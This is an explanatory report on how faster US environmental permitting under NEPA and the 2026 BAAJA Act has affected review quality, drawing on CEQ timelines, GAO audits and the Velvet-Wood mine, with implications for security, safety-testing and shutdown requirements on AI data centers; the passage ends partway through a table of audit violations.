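# What the history of faster permitting predicts for safety requirements on AI data centers

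## How permit review works and how it is shortened

A company that wants to build a pipeline, a mine or a long power line in the United States often needs permission from a federal agency, which usually has to study the project before deciding. Since the 1970s, Congress and the agencies have shortened that study in various ways. Did the reviews get worse as they got faster, and what does that suggest will happen if the government attaches security, safety-testing or emergency-shutdown requirements to the permits of the largest AI data centers?

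Much of the history of faster permitting concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. It binds agencies rather than companies, and it applies only when an agency has a decision to make. A data center may therefore never need a NEPA review if it is on private land, buys its power from the local utility, and needs only state and county permits.

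The rules for permit review changed when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. Its NEPA provisions took effect at signing, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), and agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures to match. Nearly all the evidence on faster permitting comes from permitting under the older rules.

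### Three levels of review, one project

A hypothetical company is building a 300-megawatt data center in the Nevada desert. At that size it is a frontier compute facility, a data center large enough to train or run the most capable AI models (roughly, one drawing more than 100 megawatts). The company owns the site, but its electricity must cross six miles of public land. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages that land, must decide whether to grant a right-of-way. NEPA applies to that decision, and the amount of study required depends on what the company wants to put on that land.

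If a power line already crosses the six miles and the company only needs to put heavier wires on the existing towers, which engineers call reconductoring, the Bureau could use a categorical exclusion. This is a class of actions that an agency or Congress has decided normally needs no further study. An employee confirms that the job belongs to the class, checks for anything unusual about the route and signs off, sometimes on a form of a page or two. Nobody compares alternatives, and neighbors may not hear about the job until crews arrive.

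If the company wants to build a new line beside a county road where none exists, the harm is probably small, but the Bureau does not know that. It writes an environmental assessment, a shorter document used to decide whether the project needs a full impact statement. Staff describe the line, the reasons for it, some alternatives, and the likely effects on wildlife, soil and archaeological sites. If they expect no significant effect, the Bureau issues a finding that says so and can grant the right-of-way. Often the finding depends on the company agreeing to reduce the harm, for example by moving three towers away from a nesting site, so that the expected harm falls below the threshold. Such a promise does little unless the Bureau makes it a permit condition, a duty written into the right-of-way that the company must keep meeting after approval.

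A third version of the project puts the whole campus on public land, with its own gas-fired power plant. Significant effects are likely, so the Bureau must write an environmental impact statement, the longest NEPA document. The Bureau customarily announces the study, asks the public what to examine, publishes a draft, takes comments, answers them in a final version, and then explains its choice in a record of decision. The statement must cover reasonably foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

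Completing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies a company's permit, and separate laws generally govern the authorization itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*.

### How an exclusion comes to exist, and how it can fail

An agency normally bases a categorical exclusion on its own past environmental assessments. Staff review the assessments for one kind of project, such as burying fiber-optic cable along a road. If one after another ended in a finding of no significant impact, the next one probably will too, and writing it would waste time. The agency then drafts a definition with limits that match those past projects, such as a maximum acreage and a restriction to previously disturbed ground. It consults the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA,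 before publishing the exclusion. Congress can also write an exclusion into a statute without such a record, as it did in 2005 for certain oil and gas wells.

The reasoning is sensible, but it has two weaknesses. First, an assessment is a prediction, so a hundred findings of no significant impact don't establish that the effects were small unless somebody checked afterward. Second, some of those findings depended on bargains like the one over the three towers. If the agency stops requiring the assessment without writing the bargain's terms into the definition of the exclusion, it keeps the conclusion without the conditions that justified it.

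Even a well-designed exclusion covers only what is normal for its class. Agencies are supposed to catch the exceptions by checking for extraordinary circumstances, which are features of a particular project that can bar the use of the exclusion. Their lists include a protected species on the site, a wetland, a sacred or historic place, buried waste, and effects that scientists cannot predict with confidence. An employee checks the project against the list before relying on the exclusion. If something on the list is present, the agency still has to judge whether the effect could be significant. For example, if surveyors find tortoise burrows under two of the towers in Nevada, the Bureau might order an assessment, or it might keep the exclusion and tell the crew to work in the months when tortoises are underground.

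The review therefore depends on whether someone checks the site's conditions. An employee working from the application form may never learn about the burrows. If an employee checks but writes nothing down, an auditor can't tell whether the decision was careful. The lists also concern matters such as tortoises and wetlands, so an employee could apply one perfectly to an AI data center and never consider whether a foreign intelligence service might want to get inside.

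The 2026 Act relies more heavily on exclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarizes the bill as introduced, describes a provision that lets an agency combine two or more exclusions on a single project, except where they overlap and each depends on a size or cost limit. The combination may have no track record, even though each exclusion may have a good one.

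### What it would mean for a review to get worse

People who argue about permitting often talk past each other because "quality" names three separate things, and each calls for its own evidence.

One measure of review quality is whether the documents are complete and accurate. Auditors can test this directly by drawing a sample of files, comparing them with the agency's own rules, and counting the missing signatures, skipped checks and projects that never belonged in the class. If quality fell, the error rate would be higher after a change than before it, or higher on the fast route than on the slow one, when auditors applied the same standard to comparable files. Length is a poor measure because a 900-page statement can still be wrong about the issue that matters most. Court losses reveal flaws only in the small, unrepresentative group of projects that somebody sued over.

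Quality can also mean that the agency learned something and changed its decision. Comparing the applicant's first proposal with the agency's decision can show this, for example when the agency moved a route, added a condition or refused the permit. If review has become a formality, such changes should be fewer or smaller. But this comparison is an imperfect measure, because a developer who expects a tough review may fix the design before applying. A strict system could therefore show fewer changes than a lax one.

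Most people care about harm, such as a spill, a collapsed dam or a dangerous drug that a better review would have caught. Investigators can trace a single disaster back to a check that nobody made, and statisticians can compare accident rates between projects reviewed quickly and slowly. The statistical comparison is difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that one project in a thousand does serious harm under good review, and two in a thousand under bad review. Among 500 projects, we would expect an average of half an accident under good review and one under bad review. Even under bad review, there is a better than one-in-three chance of no serious accident. An accident-free record over 500 projects is therefore weak evidence that the review was good, and the same record over a few dozen frontier compute facilities would be weaker still.

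Comparisons also suffer from selection effects, which can bias results in either direction because agencies put easier or more urgent projects on the faster route. An agency that sends its simplest wells through an exclusion will find that excluded wells leak less, regardless of how the exclusion affected the quality of review. Drug regulators who speed up medicines for dying patients may find more safety problems among the fast approvals, as much because of the disease and the limited early evidence as because of the faster review.

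### Five ways to shorten a review

Governments can speed up permitting by different methods, which remove different parts of the process. Executive Order 14318, President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, uses several at once.

**Exemption** removes the study. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson 2026) distinguishes two forms. Congress can narrow the definition of a "major federal action" so that a decision falls outside NEPA, or it can create an exclusion, so that NEPA applies but the agency skips the assessment and the impact statement. The 2026 Act does both. Its exclusions include certain work on natural gas pipelines, geothermal tests and some infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. The distinction matters for quality because an agency ordinarily still checks an excluded activity for extraordinary circumstances, while a decision outside NEPA gets no check under that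 law.

Exempting a class of projects from review preserves quality when the projects really are harmless and staff spend the time saved on harder cases, but quality falls when an unusual project passes as an ordinary one and nobody notices. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, defends the new exclusions for reconductoring (replacing the wires on existing power lines) and for upgrades to existing gas pipelines. These are among the most favorable cases for exemption because the towers and pipes are already there.

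A **priority designation**, or fast-track designation, is an official status that changes a project's place in the schedule. The main one for infrastructure is FAST-41, which Congress created in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*, it covers projects that cost more than $200 million and are likely to need several federal permits or an impact statement, and it sets a two-year goal and a unified schedule for their environmental reviews. After the sponsor applies for coverage, the agencies involved agree on a timetable, post it on a public website called the Permitting Dashboard, and must explain any missed dates.

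FAST-41 does not change any standards. It mostly removes waiting, such as the months in which one agency holds an application because another has not started. Early coordination may even improve a review, because the wildlife biologist sees the route before the engineers are committed to it. But staff who work on projects with published schedules have less time for other projects, so reviews that nobody is tracking may suffer. Officials must also explain a missed date in public but not a thin analysis, which gives them more reason to meet the date than to be thorough.

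The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 added **deadlines and page limits** to NEPA. An agency gets one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. An assessment may run to 75 pages and an impact statement to 150, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. The agency can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can go to court over a missed one. The 2026 Act adds a one-year limit for deciding on a complete application that needs neither document. Johansson points out that an agency can meet this deadline by denying the application.

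It also adds some unusual penalties. David Bookbinder, a critic of the Act, described them in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a memo written while it was still a bill. He reports that if an agency missed a deadline, the senior career officials involved would have to spend at least half of each week fixing the failure, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the work was finished. The travel rule was still in the bill in November, when *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, from the Democrats on the two Senate committees behind the bill (ENR and EPW), listed a clarification about how the rule applied to the Army Corps of Engineers.

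How much a deadline harms a review depends on what it cuts. Cutting the eight months a draft sat in an inbox does no harm, but cutting the second of two spring seasons a biologist needed to count nesting birds loses data. Agencies can protect the quality of a review by asking for surveys before they accept an application as complete, though this hides the delay in a period that nobody times. They can similarly get around page limits by moving detail into appendices. An agency that loses staff and gains a deadline has few ways to save time other than cutting the analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorize and then appropriate enough money to restore the agencies' capacity if it wants them to permit well.

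**Delegation** shifts the drafting from the agency to the applicant. The 2023 law lets an applicant prepare its own assessment or impact statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must still check the document and remains responsible for its content. The applicant often knows the project best and can hire faster than the government, but it also has several hundred million dollars that depend on a particular conclusion. Quality therefore depends on whether agency staff have the skill and time to find what the applicant left out, which is harder than finding errors.

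A related method lets an agency rely on a review that someone else did for another purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new grounds for not writing a NEPA document include a functionally equivalent state, tribal or other federal review. Bookbinder objects that the bill sets no requirements for the adequacy of a substituted state or tribal review. The substitution removes duplicate work if the state's process is demanding, but otherwise it amounts to an exemption.

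**Limits on lawsuits** weaken the outside check on a review without changing the review itself. Under the old rules, a challenger had up to six years to sue over a NEPA review, and a judge who found a serious flaw could cancel the approval. The 2026 Act allows 150 days. As Joule Post explains, only people who raised the issue during the comment period can sue, and the court can only send the review back for correction while the project goes ahead.

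Bookbinder predicts that agencies will put "absolutely minimal effort" into reviews, because a bad one no longer puts the project at risk. This is the clearest explanation anyone has offered for why reviews would get worse in general, but Bookbinder also gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. By this account, the 150-day limit on filing suit is not much of a problem, since people who followed a review can decide quickly whether to sue. The threat that lawsuits posed to projects had also shrunk before the Act. Judges had grown reluctant to cancel permits because they expected the agency to reach the same result on the second try, and in the 2025 case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* the Supreme Court told courts to give agencies substantial deference over what a NEPA review covers and how well.

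Supporters of the Act have a different view of what the threat of lawsuits accomplished. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors the Act, calls NEPA reviews burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. On this view, agencies that fear a lawsuit pad their reviews against every conceivable complaint, and the padding informs nobody. The two sides disagree about a factual question, whether the extra work that lawsuits provoked went into finding things out or into protecting agencies in court. The Act has been law for too short a time to settle it.

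### Study and disclose, or meet a standard

All five methods mainly affect procedural duties. NEPA requires an agency to study and disclose environmental effects, but not to choose the least harmful option. The 2026 Act now states explicitly that NEPA mandates no particular outcome. Under NEPA, an agency may find that a power line will ruin a valley, publish the finding and still approve the line.

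A substantive duty requires someone to meet a standard. A Clean Air Act permit for a data center's gas turbines, for example, limits how much nitrogen oxide they may emit, and an operator who exceeds the limit has broken the law even if its paperwork was thorough. Shortening the NEPA review does not loosen that limit, so the Nevada company could receive an exclusion for its power line and still have to meet its emissions limit.

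This is partly good news for people who want safety requirements on AI data centers, because most of the proposed security and shutdown requirements are substantive. But someone still has to write a standard that fits the site, often using facts from the study that faster permitting cuts, and someone has to inspect afterwards. The standard is also imposed as a condition of a permit, so if Congress exempts a project from the permit as well as from NEPA, the standard no longer applies.

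Three kinds of requirement are under discussion for frontier compute facilities, and they differ in how much they depend on the review.

A **security requirement** is a duty to protect a facility, its chips and the AI models stored there from theft or sabotage. A permit might require that no single employee can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model elsewhere) and that a government team try to break in once a year. This is substantive because it can be tested by whether the team gets in. But the right design depends on the building, the staff and the likely attackers, so a reviewer who spends a week on the application will write a more generic condition than one who spends six months.

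A **safety-testing requirement** is a duty to check AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. For example, the operator might have to give government evaluators 30 days with each new model, before it goes into service at the site, to find out whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. If the operator only has to run the test and report the result, the requirement is procedural, like NEPA, and the operator can use the model even if the result is alarming. If a failed test keeps the model out of service, the requirement is substantive, like an emissions limit. Either kind fits poorly with permitting, because an agency permits a building once, while the models inside may change every few months. A review before construction therefore cannot examine the models that the requirement covers.

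An **emergency-shutdown requirement** obliges a facility to be able to stop its computing or power use quickly when its operator or an authority orders it. A permit might require the operator to cut its computing load to almost nothing within ten minutes of an order, and to prove it can do so in a drill twice a year. Texas already has a similar rule to protect the electric grid. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, new customers drawing 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut their load when the grid runs short. Of the three requirements, this one depends most on timing, because switches, backup generators and cooling systems are installed during construction. An operator who learns of the requirement too late will have to pay to rebuild or ask for a waiver.

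## What counts of reviews, timelines and lawsuits show

Researchers who want to find out whether faster permitting made reviews worse have no list of every review that agencies did, the route each one took, and what happened to the project afterward. The federal government does have a good count of impact statements, a fair record of how long they take, and a rough tally of lawsuits. Both sides of the permitting debate rely on these numbers, mostly because they have little other data.

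### What agencies do not write down

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to establish how many NEPA reviews agencies complete, what the reviews cost, and how often people sue over them. Its report, *National Environmental Policy Act: Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014), says that agencies do not routinely count their environmental assessments or categorical exclusions, and that the best breakdown is an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality. By that estimate, about 95 percent of reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent are environmental assessments, and less than 1 percent are environmental impact statements.

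The Council based that estimate on information from agencies. The mix was similar among projects funded by the 2009 economic stimulus law, though GAO warned that those projects may not be typical. The mix varies considerably by agency. Between 2008 and 2012 the Department of Energy used exclusions for 95 percent of its 9,060 reviews, and the Forest Service for 78 percent of its 14,574. Officials at both agencies said the true shares were probably higher, because their systems leave out some routine exclusions.

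The work behind an exclusion also varies by agency. Energy Department officials said theirs usually take a day or two. The Forest Service averaged 177 days in 2012 because it signs off only after finishing every consultation the project needs. That is about six times as long as a typical assessment at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which officials there said takes a month. So a 95 percent exclusion rate doesn't mean that 95 percent of projects went unreviewed, but not every agency is as careful as the Forest Service.

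Even the impact statements, which agencies must file centrally, are hard to count. For 2008 through 2012, GAO compared three tallies of draft and final statements, which totaled 2,317, 2,321 and 2,363. These totals are close, but counts for a single agency can differ widely. In 2012 the professional association of NEPA practitioners counted 56 statements from the Bureau of Land Management, while the Bureau's officials reported 20.

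GAO found even less on what reviews achieve. Agencies described the benefits in words and examples. The Energy Department, for instance, published a collection of NEPA "success stories," including one in which public comments led planners to consider different routes for energy corridors across 11 western states. This is evidence that a review can inform a decision, but the collection cannot show how often reviews matter, because the department had no reason to include those that changed nothing.

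A decade later, the records still had this gap. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) acknowledges that no comprehensive government-wide data exist on how long assessments and exclusions take. The 2026 Act moves more projects into exclusions. If the quality of exclusions then falls, no national count will show it.

### Impact statements got faster

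The Council's timeline data are the best administrative record available. Its staff measured the time from the public notice that starts each study to the final impact statement, for 1,903 statements published between 2010 and 2024. The median was 3.2 years for 2010 through 2018 and has fallen since.

| Year of final statement | Share done within two years | Median years to complete |
|---|---|---|
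| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

These figures don't fit well with the usual account of the problem. An Associated Press story on the 2026 Act, published by MPR News as *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), reported that the current process "often" takes five years or more. Some impact statements do take that long, and 15 of the 1,903 took between 13 and 14 years. But agencies finished 542 of them, more than a quarter, within two years, and impact statements are the slowest 1 percent or so of reviews.

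Most of the improvement came before Congress set the two-year deadline in 2023, since the median had already dropped from 3.6 years to 2.5 by 2021. The later figures cannot show whether the deadline caused the rest because, as the Council on Environmental Quality points out, it sorts statements by the year in which agencies finished them. The deadline became law in June 2023 and the data stop in December 2024, so any statement that an agency both started and finished in that window took at most 19 months and met the deadline. Any that would miss it were still unfinished, and so were missing from the data.

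The Council suggests survival analysis, a method doctors use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. An analyst would group statements by the year they began and count each unfinished one as taking at least as long as it has so far. That would give a fair test of the 2023 deadline.

Other features of the data make agencies look faster than they are. The Council leaves out statements that agencies withdrew or canceled, so its figures omit projects abandoned because of delay. Its 2024 rules required agencies to announce such withdrawals, but Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (2026) reports that the Council finished rescinding its NEPA rules in January 2026. Abandoned projects may now be harder to find. The count also starts at the public notice, although Transportation and Energy Department officials told GAO that a large volume of work happens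 before then. A deadline that runs from the notice gives agencies a reason to do more of the work before it.

The Council's figures show that the median time from the start of a review to the record of decision fell from 3.5 years in 2010 through 2018 to 2.5 years in 2021 through 2024. Comparing the headline numbers in the Council's 2020 and 2025 editions overstates the improvement, because the 2020 edition timed reviews to the record of decision and the 2025 edition stops at the final statement, which typically comes 2.8 months earlier.

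Changes in length are harder to follow because the 2025 edition has no page counts. For earlier years, the R Street Institute (2021) reported that the median statement peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, against a historical median of 397. The median review still took 3.6 years in 2019, about the same as the 3.5 years in 2013 through 2016, even though statements had become about a third shorter. A page limit shortens only the writing, which is probably a small part of the time a review takes compared with surveys, consultations and waiting.

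None of this directly measures the quality of reviews, because a year saved by shortening the time drafts sit idle looks the same in the Council's spreadsheet as a year saved by cutting fieldwork.

### Lawsuits are a poor test of quality

Court records look more promising because a judge reads the review, but lawsuits are fairly rare. According to GAO, plaintiffs filed 189 NEPA cases in 1974, 106 in 1994, an average of 129 a year from 2001 through 2008, and 94 in 2011. The Energy Department and the Forest Service alone completed about 4,700 reviews a year in this period. Even if all 94 suits in 2011 had been against those two agencies, plaintiffs would have challenged only about 2 percent of their reviews.

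About half of the case outcomes that the Council recorded, however, involved impact statements, which make up less than 1 percent of reviews. An impact statement was therefore about a hundred times as likely to end up in court as an assessment or an exclusion. We can learn something from court records about the biggest and most controversial projects, but almost nothing about the other 99 percent of reviews.

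The government usually wins, but its success rate ranges from about 54 to 86 percent depending on which cases and outcomes are counted. In 2011, 99 of 146 outcomes (68 percent) were judgments for the agency or dismissals without a settlement. Counting the 18 settlements as successes raises the rate to 80 percent. Federal appeals courts sided with the government in 24 of 28 cases in 2012, or 86 percent. A study cited by GAO found that the Forest Service won nearly 54 percent of its land management cases, lost about 23 percent and settled the rest.

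Even a single agreed win rate would be a bad measure of review quality. Judges in these cases mostly ask whether the agency took the required steps and considered the evidence, and they leave disputed predictions to the agency. According to a legal treatise that GAO quotes, the government almost always wins when the challenge is to the adequacy of a reasonably complete impact statement. Results are more even when the question is whether the agency should have written one at all. The win rate depends heavily on which question plaintiffs bring. It also depends on who can afford to sue, so a careful review of a popular canyon may draw more lawsuits than a sloppy review of a remote gravel pit. Settlements remove more cases before a judge rules on them.

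Agencies can also improve their record in court without improving their reviews. According to GAO, the Council has observed that writing a "litigation-proof" statement may add cost and time without necessarily improving the document. This supports the Institute for Progress's complaint that fear of lawsuits leads to padding, but it is officials' observation, and nobody has measured how much of the extra material was padding.

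The R Street Institute, however, reported that agencies that spend longer preparing NEPA documents tend to win more often in court. It also found that the Forest Service, which has short timelines, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit, and concluded that shorter statements could do as much harm as good. Haste may produce weaker reviews. But the Forest Service also approves logging in public forests, which is what its opponents generally sue over, so it might attract more suits than other agencies even if it took twice as long. The correlation is worth investigating, but it falls well short of showing that faster reviews cause agencies to lose cases.

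Agencies' win rates in court will be an even weaker measure of review quality from now on. The Supreme Court told courts in 2025 to defer to agencies, and lawsuits now face a 150-day limit, so agencies should face fewer cases and win more of them even if their reviews are no better.

The Environmental Protection Agency must comment publicly on the adequacy of every draft impact statement, and until 2018 it also graded them. Each draft got a letter for the project's environmental effects and a number for whether the document contained enough information. The number was the nearest thing to a government-wide score for completeness, though it covered only drafts, which agencies could fix after a bad grade, and not assessments or exclusions. Researchers could have used it to check whether drafts got worse as agencies got faster. But the EPA stopped grading five years before Congress imposed deadlines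 and page limits, so there are no scores for drafts written under those limits.

### How a worse route can look safer

Even if somebody collected the missing data, the selection effect could hide the harm that a fast route does, as a small example shows.

A hypothetical agency handles 2,000 projects. Half are easy, such as new wires on old towers, and half are hard, such as a new line through a canyon. Under full review, 1 percent of the easy projects and 10 percent of the hard ones do serious harm. The fast route doubles those rates to 2 percent and 20 percent. Staff sensibly send most of the easy projects down the fast route and keep most of the hard ones for full review.

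| Route | Easy projects (harmful) | Hard projects (harmful) | All projects (harmful) | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 900 (18) | 100 (20) | 1,000 (38) | 3.8% |
| Full review | 100 (1) | 900 (90) | 1,000 (91) | 9.1% |

Of the 1,000 fast-route projects, 38 went wrong. If they had gone through full review instead, 19 would have gone wrong, 9 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. The fast route therefore doubled the harm, but an analyst who has only the last column will report that it is more than twice as safe.

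The remedy is to compare projects of similar difficulty, which requires someone to record how hard each project looks before anyone chooses its review route. Agencies that do not count their exclusions are unlikely to have done this. Judging difficulty afterward is unreliable because a project that got through review smoothly tends to look easy in hindsight.

A fixed threshold can sometimes serve the same purpose. The 2026 Act excludes some infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. A $9.8 million repair is much like a $10.2 million one, except that the cheaper one can skip the assessment. Comparing harm from repairs just below the threshold with harm from those just above it would remove most of the selection effect, unless companies had trimmed or split their projects to qualify for the exclusion.

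FAST-41 is harder to evaluate this way. It has a $200 million threshold, but sponsors must also apply, and those who do probably tend to have funding and a design in place. Such projects would often finish early even without a published timetable. If FAST-41 projects were faster than the Council's median, part of the difference would come from the program and part from the kind of company that joins it, and comparing the two durations would not show how much came from each. Counting how many projects met their Permitting Dashboard dates doesn't help much either, because the agencies themselves agree to those dates.

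### Eleven days for a uranium mine

The most extreme test of speed so far came in the spring of 2025, after President Trump declared a national energy emergency. In response, the Department of the Interior (2025) announced procedures for energy and critical mineral projects that would take "a multi-year process down to just 28 days at most." Projects that need only an environmental assessment get about 14 days. The Department's memo applies the procedures to actions whether or not they are likely to have significant effects. The Department did not ask for public comment on the procedures, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, and a coalition of states challenged the emergency declaration on May 9.

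Velvet-Wood, an underground uranium and vanadium mine in southeastern Utah, was the first project to complete the faster review. It last produced ore in 1984, and the company Anfield wanted to reopen and extend it. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Approves Utah Uranium-Vanadium Mine to Strengthen U.S. Mineral Security* presents the approval as a turning point. Critics quoted in E&E News' *An 11-day NEPA review* argued that the approval was illegal.

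The eleven days run from May 12, when an Interior official approved Anfield's request for emergency treatment, to May 23, when officials signed the decision. The Bureau of Land Management's *Velvet-Wood Mine Plan of Operations Modification* (2025), which contains the assessment and the decision, records that the Bureau's specialists began discussing the plan on April 28 and visited the site on May 1. A consultant had surveyed the wildlife in 2023, and Utah had already granted an air permit, a water right and a permit to discharge treated water. Eighteen Bureau employees worked on the assessment. Reviews go this fast partly because of earlier work and partly because many people are assigned to one project, which leaves fewer for others.

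Interior calls the assessment "rigorous and thorough." It is a real assessment that examines four issues in detail and 23 more in brief, but it also shows signs of haste. A passage on dust says that Energy Fuels, a different company, would control the dust, which is probably text left over from a document about another mine. A blank template page, with a placeholder for the title, remains at the end of the appendix. The long-term rate for pumping water out of the mine is 25 gallons a minute in one chapter and 15 to 20 in another. None of these errors would have changed the decision, and slower assessments have errors too.

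The gap in the groundwater analysis is more serious. Reopening the mine means pumping out the water that has filled it since the 1980s, which will lower the water table around it. Hydrologists usually predict how far by running pump tests on wells. Nobody had run any there, so the Bureau of Land Management concluded that the amount and extent of the drop "cannot be estimated at this time." It still expected little harm, because there are no other wells in the immediate area and a layer of mudstone separates the mine's water from the aquifer that feeds the local springs. That reasoning may well be right, but the Bureau didn't check it with the pump tests identified in its own assessment, and a 14-day schedule left little time to run them.

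The deadline may not be the only reason for the gap, since two monitoring wells had stood on the site untested since 2008. Some of the missing work was also postponed. Anfield must meet state limits on the water it discharges, and it plans to collect more groundwater data before it applies for another state permit. Postponing work can keep a short review from becoming a bad one if the later duties are binding and enforced. In a security review of a data center, when a useful test takes longer than the deadline allows, the reviewer would likewise have to choose between skipping it and making it a condition of the permit.

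Outsiders had little time to contribute. The Bureau wrote to 32 tribal nations and to historic preservation officials on May 13 and invited comments within seven days. Three tribal governments answered in writing, and their concerns included the emergency process itself, water and the transport of uranium. The Fish and Wildlife Service replied to the Bureau's memo on endangered species the same day. The public had no formal comment period. *Comments on Velvet-Wood Uranium Mine* (2025), a letter from the Grand Canyon Trust and The Wilderness Society dated May 22, objected to the rush. Interior approved the mine the next day, and the decision record notes that officials considered the letter. The review did affect the project, since the Bureau attached conditions that included a dust control plan and archaeological monitoring, but nobody can know whether another two months would have added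 more.

Velvet-Wood also illustrates the selection effect. The mine already existed, and 25 of the 28 acres that Anfield plans to disturb had been disturbed before. The Bureau gave the small area of new disturbance, three acres, as a main reason for finding no significant impact. If the mine runs cleanly, that will be weak evidence that 14 days is enough to review a new mine on untouched land. Georgetown Law noted that not all energy producers have benefited equally from Interior's faster reviews, so policy preferences, and not only how easy a project is, affect which projects get the quick route. The favored projects could be riskier than the rest.

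A week after the approval, Interior said it would use the same procedures for three geothermal projects, according to *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities to Approve Uranium Mine*, a law firm's note on Mondaq. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, an energy lawyer described the wider effort as still in its "early days."

Harm at Velvet-Wood is not yet measurable. Lacostales (2026), in *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*, reported that by the end of August 2026 Anfield had repaired the first 700 feet of the sloping tunnel into the mine, set off one blast and nearly finished a water-treatment plant. It had announced no ore production. Fifteen months had passed since the approval, longer than the year the 2023 law allows for an assessment. Anfield still had to complete 60 days of testing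 and reporting before it could pump out the old workings, so the drop in groundwater that the Bureau could not estimate had not yet begun.

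## What auditors found in the files on categorical exclusions

Velvet-Wood is only one file, and other mines' files might be better or worse. Auditors have read several hundred files for oil and gas wells on federal land. Section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 created five categorical exclusions for drilling and related work. Before then, the Bureau of Land Management had no exclusion specifically for drilling permits, so any well that would disturb new ground went through some form of environmental review. GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) covers the first three years under the new exclusions, fiscal 2006 through 2008.

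### Five exclusions for wells and pipelines

Most of the five exclusions are based on the idea that someone has already studied or disturbed the land. The law numbers them but doesn't name them, so the names here are descriptive.

The small-footprint exclusion covers work that disturbs less than five acres, if no more than 150 acres of the lease are disturbed in total and the Bureau already has a NEPA document specific to the site. The existing-pad exclusion covers a new well at a site drilled within the past five years. The developed-field exclusion covers a well in a developed field if a land use plan or other environmental document less than five years old treated that drilling as reasonably foreseeable. The pipeline-corridor exclusion covers a pipeline in a right-of-way corridor approved within the past five years. The minor-maintenance exclusion covers "maintenance of a minor activity,"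 which Congress did not define, but not construction or major renovation of a building.

| Exclusion | Drilling permits, 2006–2008 | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Small footprint | 889 | 328 |
| Existing pad | 1,387 | 9 |
| Developed field | 3,809 | 137 |
| Pipeline corridor | 0 | 167 |
| Minor maintenance | 2 | 169 |
| Total | 6,087 | 810 |

These totals show some of the violations. The existing-pad and developed-field exclusions cover only drilling an oil or gas well, so the 146 other approvals in those two rows were ineligible. The two drilling permits under minor maintenance were also ineligible.

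The Bureau used the exclusions for about 28 percent of the roughly 22,000 drilling permits it approved in those years. Three field offices (Pinedale in Wyoming, Farmington in New Mexico and Vernal in Utah) issued almost two-thirds of the permits that relied on exclusions.

The developed-field exclusion was the most used and the most weakly designed. It let staff rely on a land use plan, which covers a whole region and which Bureau officials described to GAO as a "30,000-foot analysis." Farmington's 2003 plan stated that it did not assess effects at particular sites and left that job to the drilling permit stage. When a company then applied for a permit, the exclusion let the office skip the site analysis by citing that same plan. Critics reasonably called this a shell game. Farmington used the exclusion 1,221 times.

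The small-footprint exclusion had no five-year limit, so in 2009 the Pinedale office could still have relied on a 1991 assessment that was far too old to support a developed-field approval.

The data center equivalent of the existing-pad exclusion would cover a new building on a campus that an agency had reviewed within the past five years. That might be sensible for dust and stormwater, but it would work poorly for security because the second building could hold much more valuable AI models than the first.

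### How the auditors chose their files

GAO drew files at random from each of the 26 field offices that had used the exclusions. For each type of exclusion, it took two files from each office with fewer than ten uses, three from each with 11 to 100, and five from each with more than 100. Some offices could not find their files, so the auditors requested extra files from other offices. The final sample had 215 approvals, and the auditors read more than 300 in all, including those they requested to follow up on problems.

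This design was good for identifying the kinds of mistakes offices made, but it could not produce a national error rate, and GAO did not offer one. The three offices that used the exclusions most approved about two-thirds of the excluded wells but supplied only 31 of the 215 files, or 14 percent. Buffalo, Wyoming, supplied 25 files and Farmington five, so the auditors had many more chances to catch a mistake in Buffalo.

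The approvals were also hard to count. Bureau headquarters reported 5,748 uses, while the field offices' data showed 6,897. Most of the gap came from offices that had approved several wells in one document and counted them as one use. Staff had also mislabeled assessments as exclusions and left off approval dates. They had sometimes used several exclusions for one project, a practice the 2026 Act now encourages, so future counts will be harder unless agencies record each exclusion separately.

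### Most offices broke a rule

GAO found six kinds of violations of the 2005 law. It did not give a total for the offices responsible, but its lists include 18 of the 26 offices.

| Violation of the law | Cases found | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| One existing-pad or developed-field approval covering several wells | 30 | 11 |
| Using those two exclusions for something other than an oil or gas well | 7 in the sample, over 140 more in office data | 11 |
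| Work outside the five-year window | 3 | 3 |
| Existing-pad approval where nobody had yet drilled | 5 | 2 |
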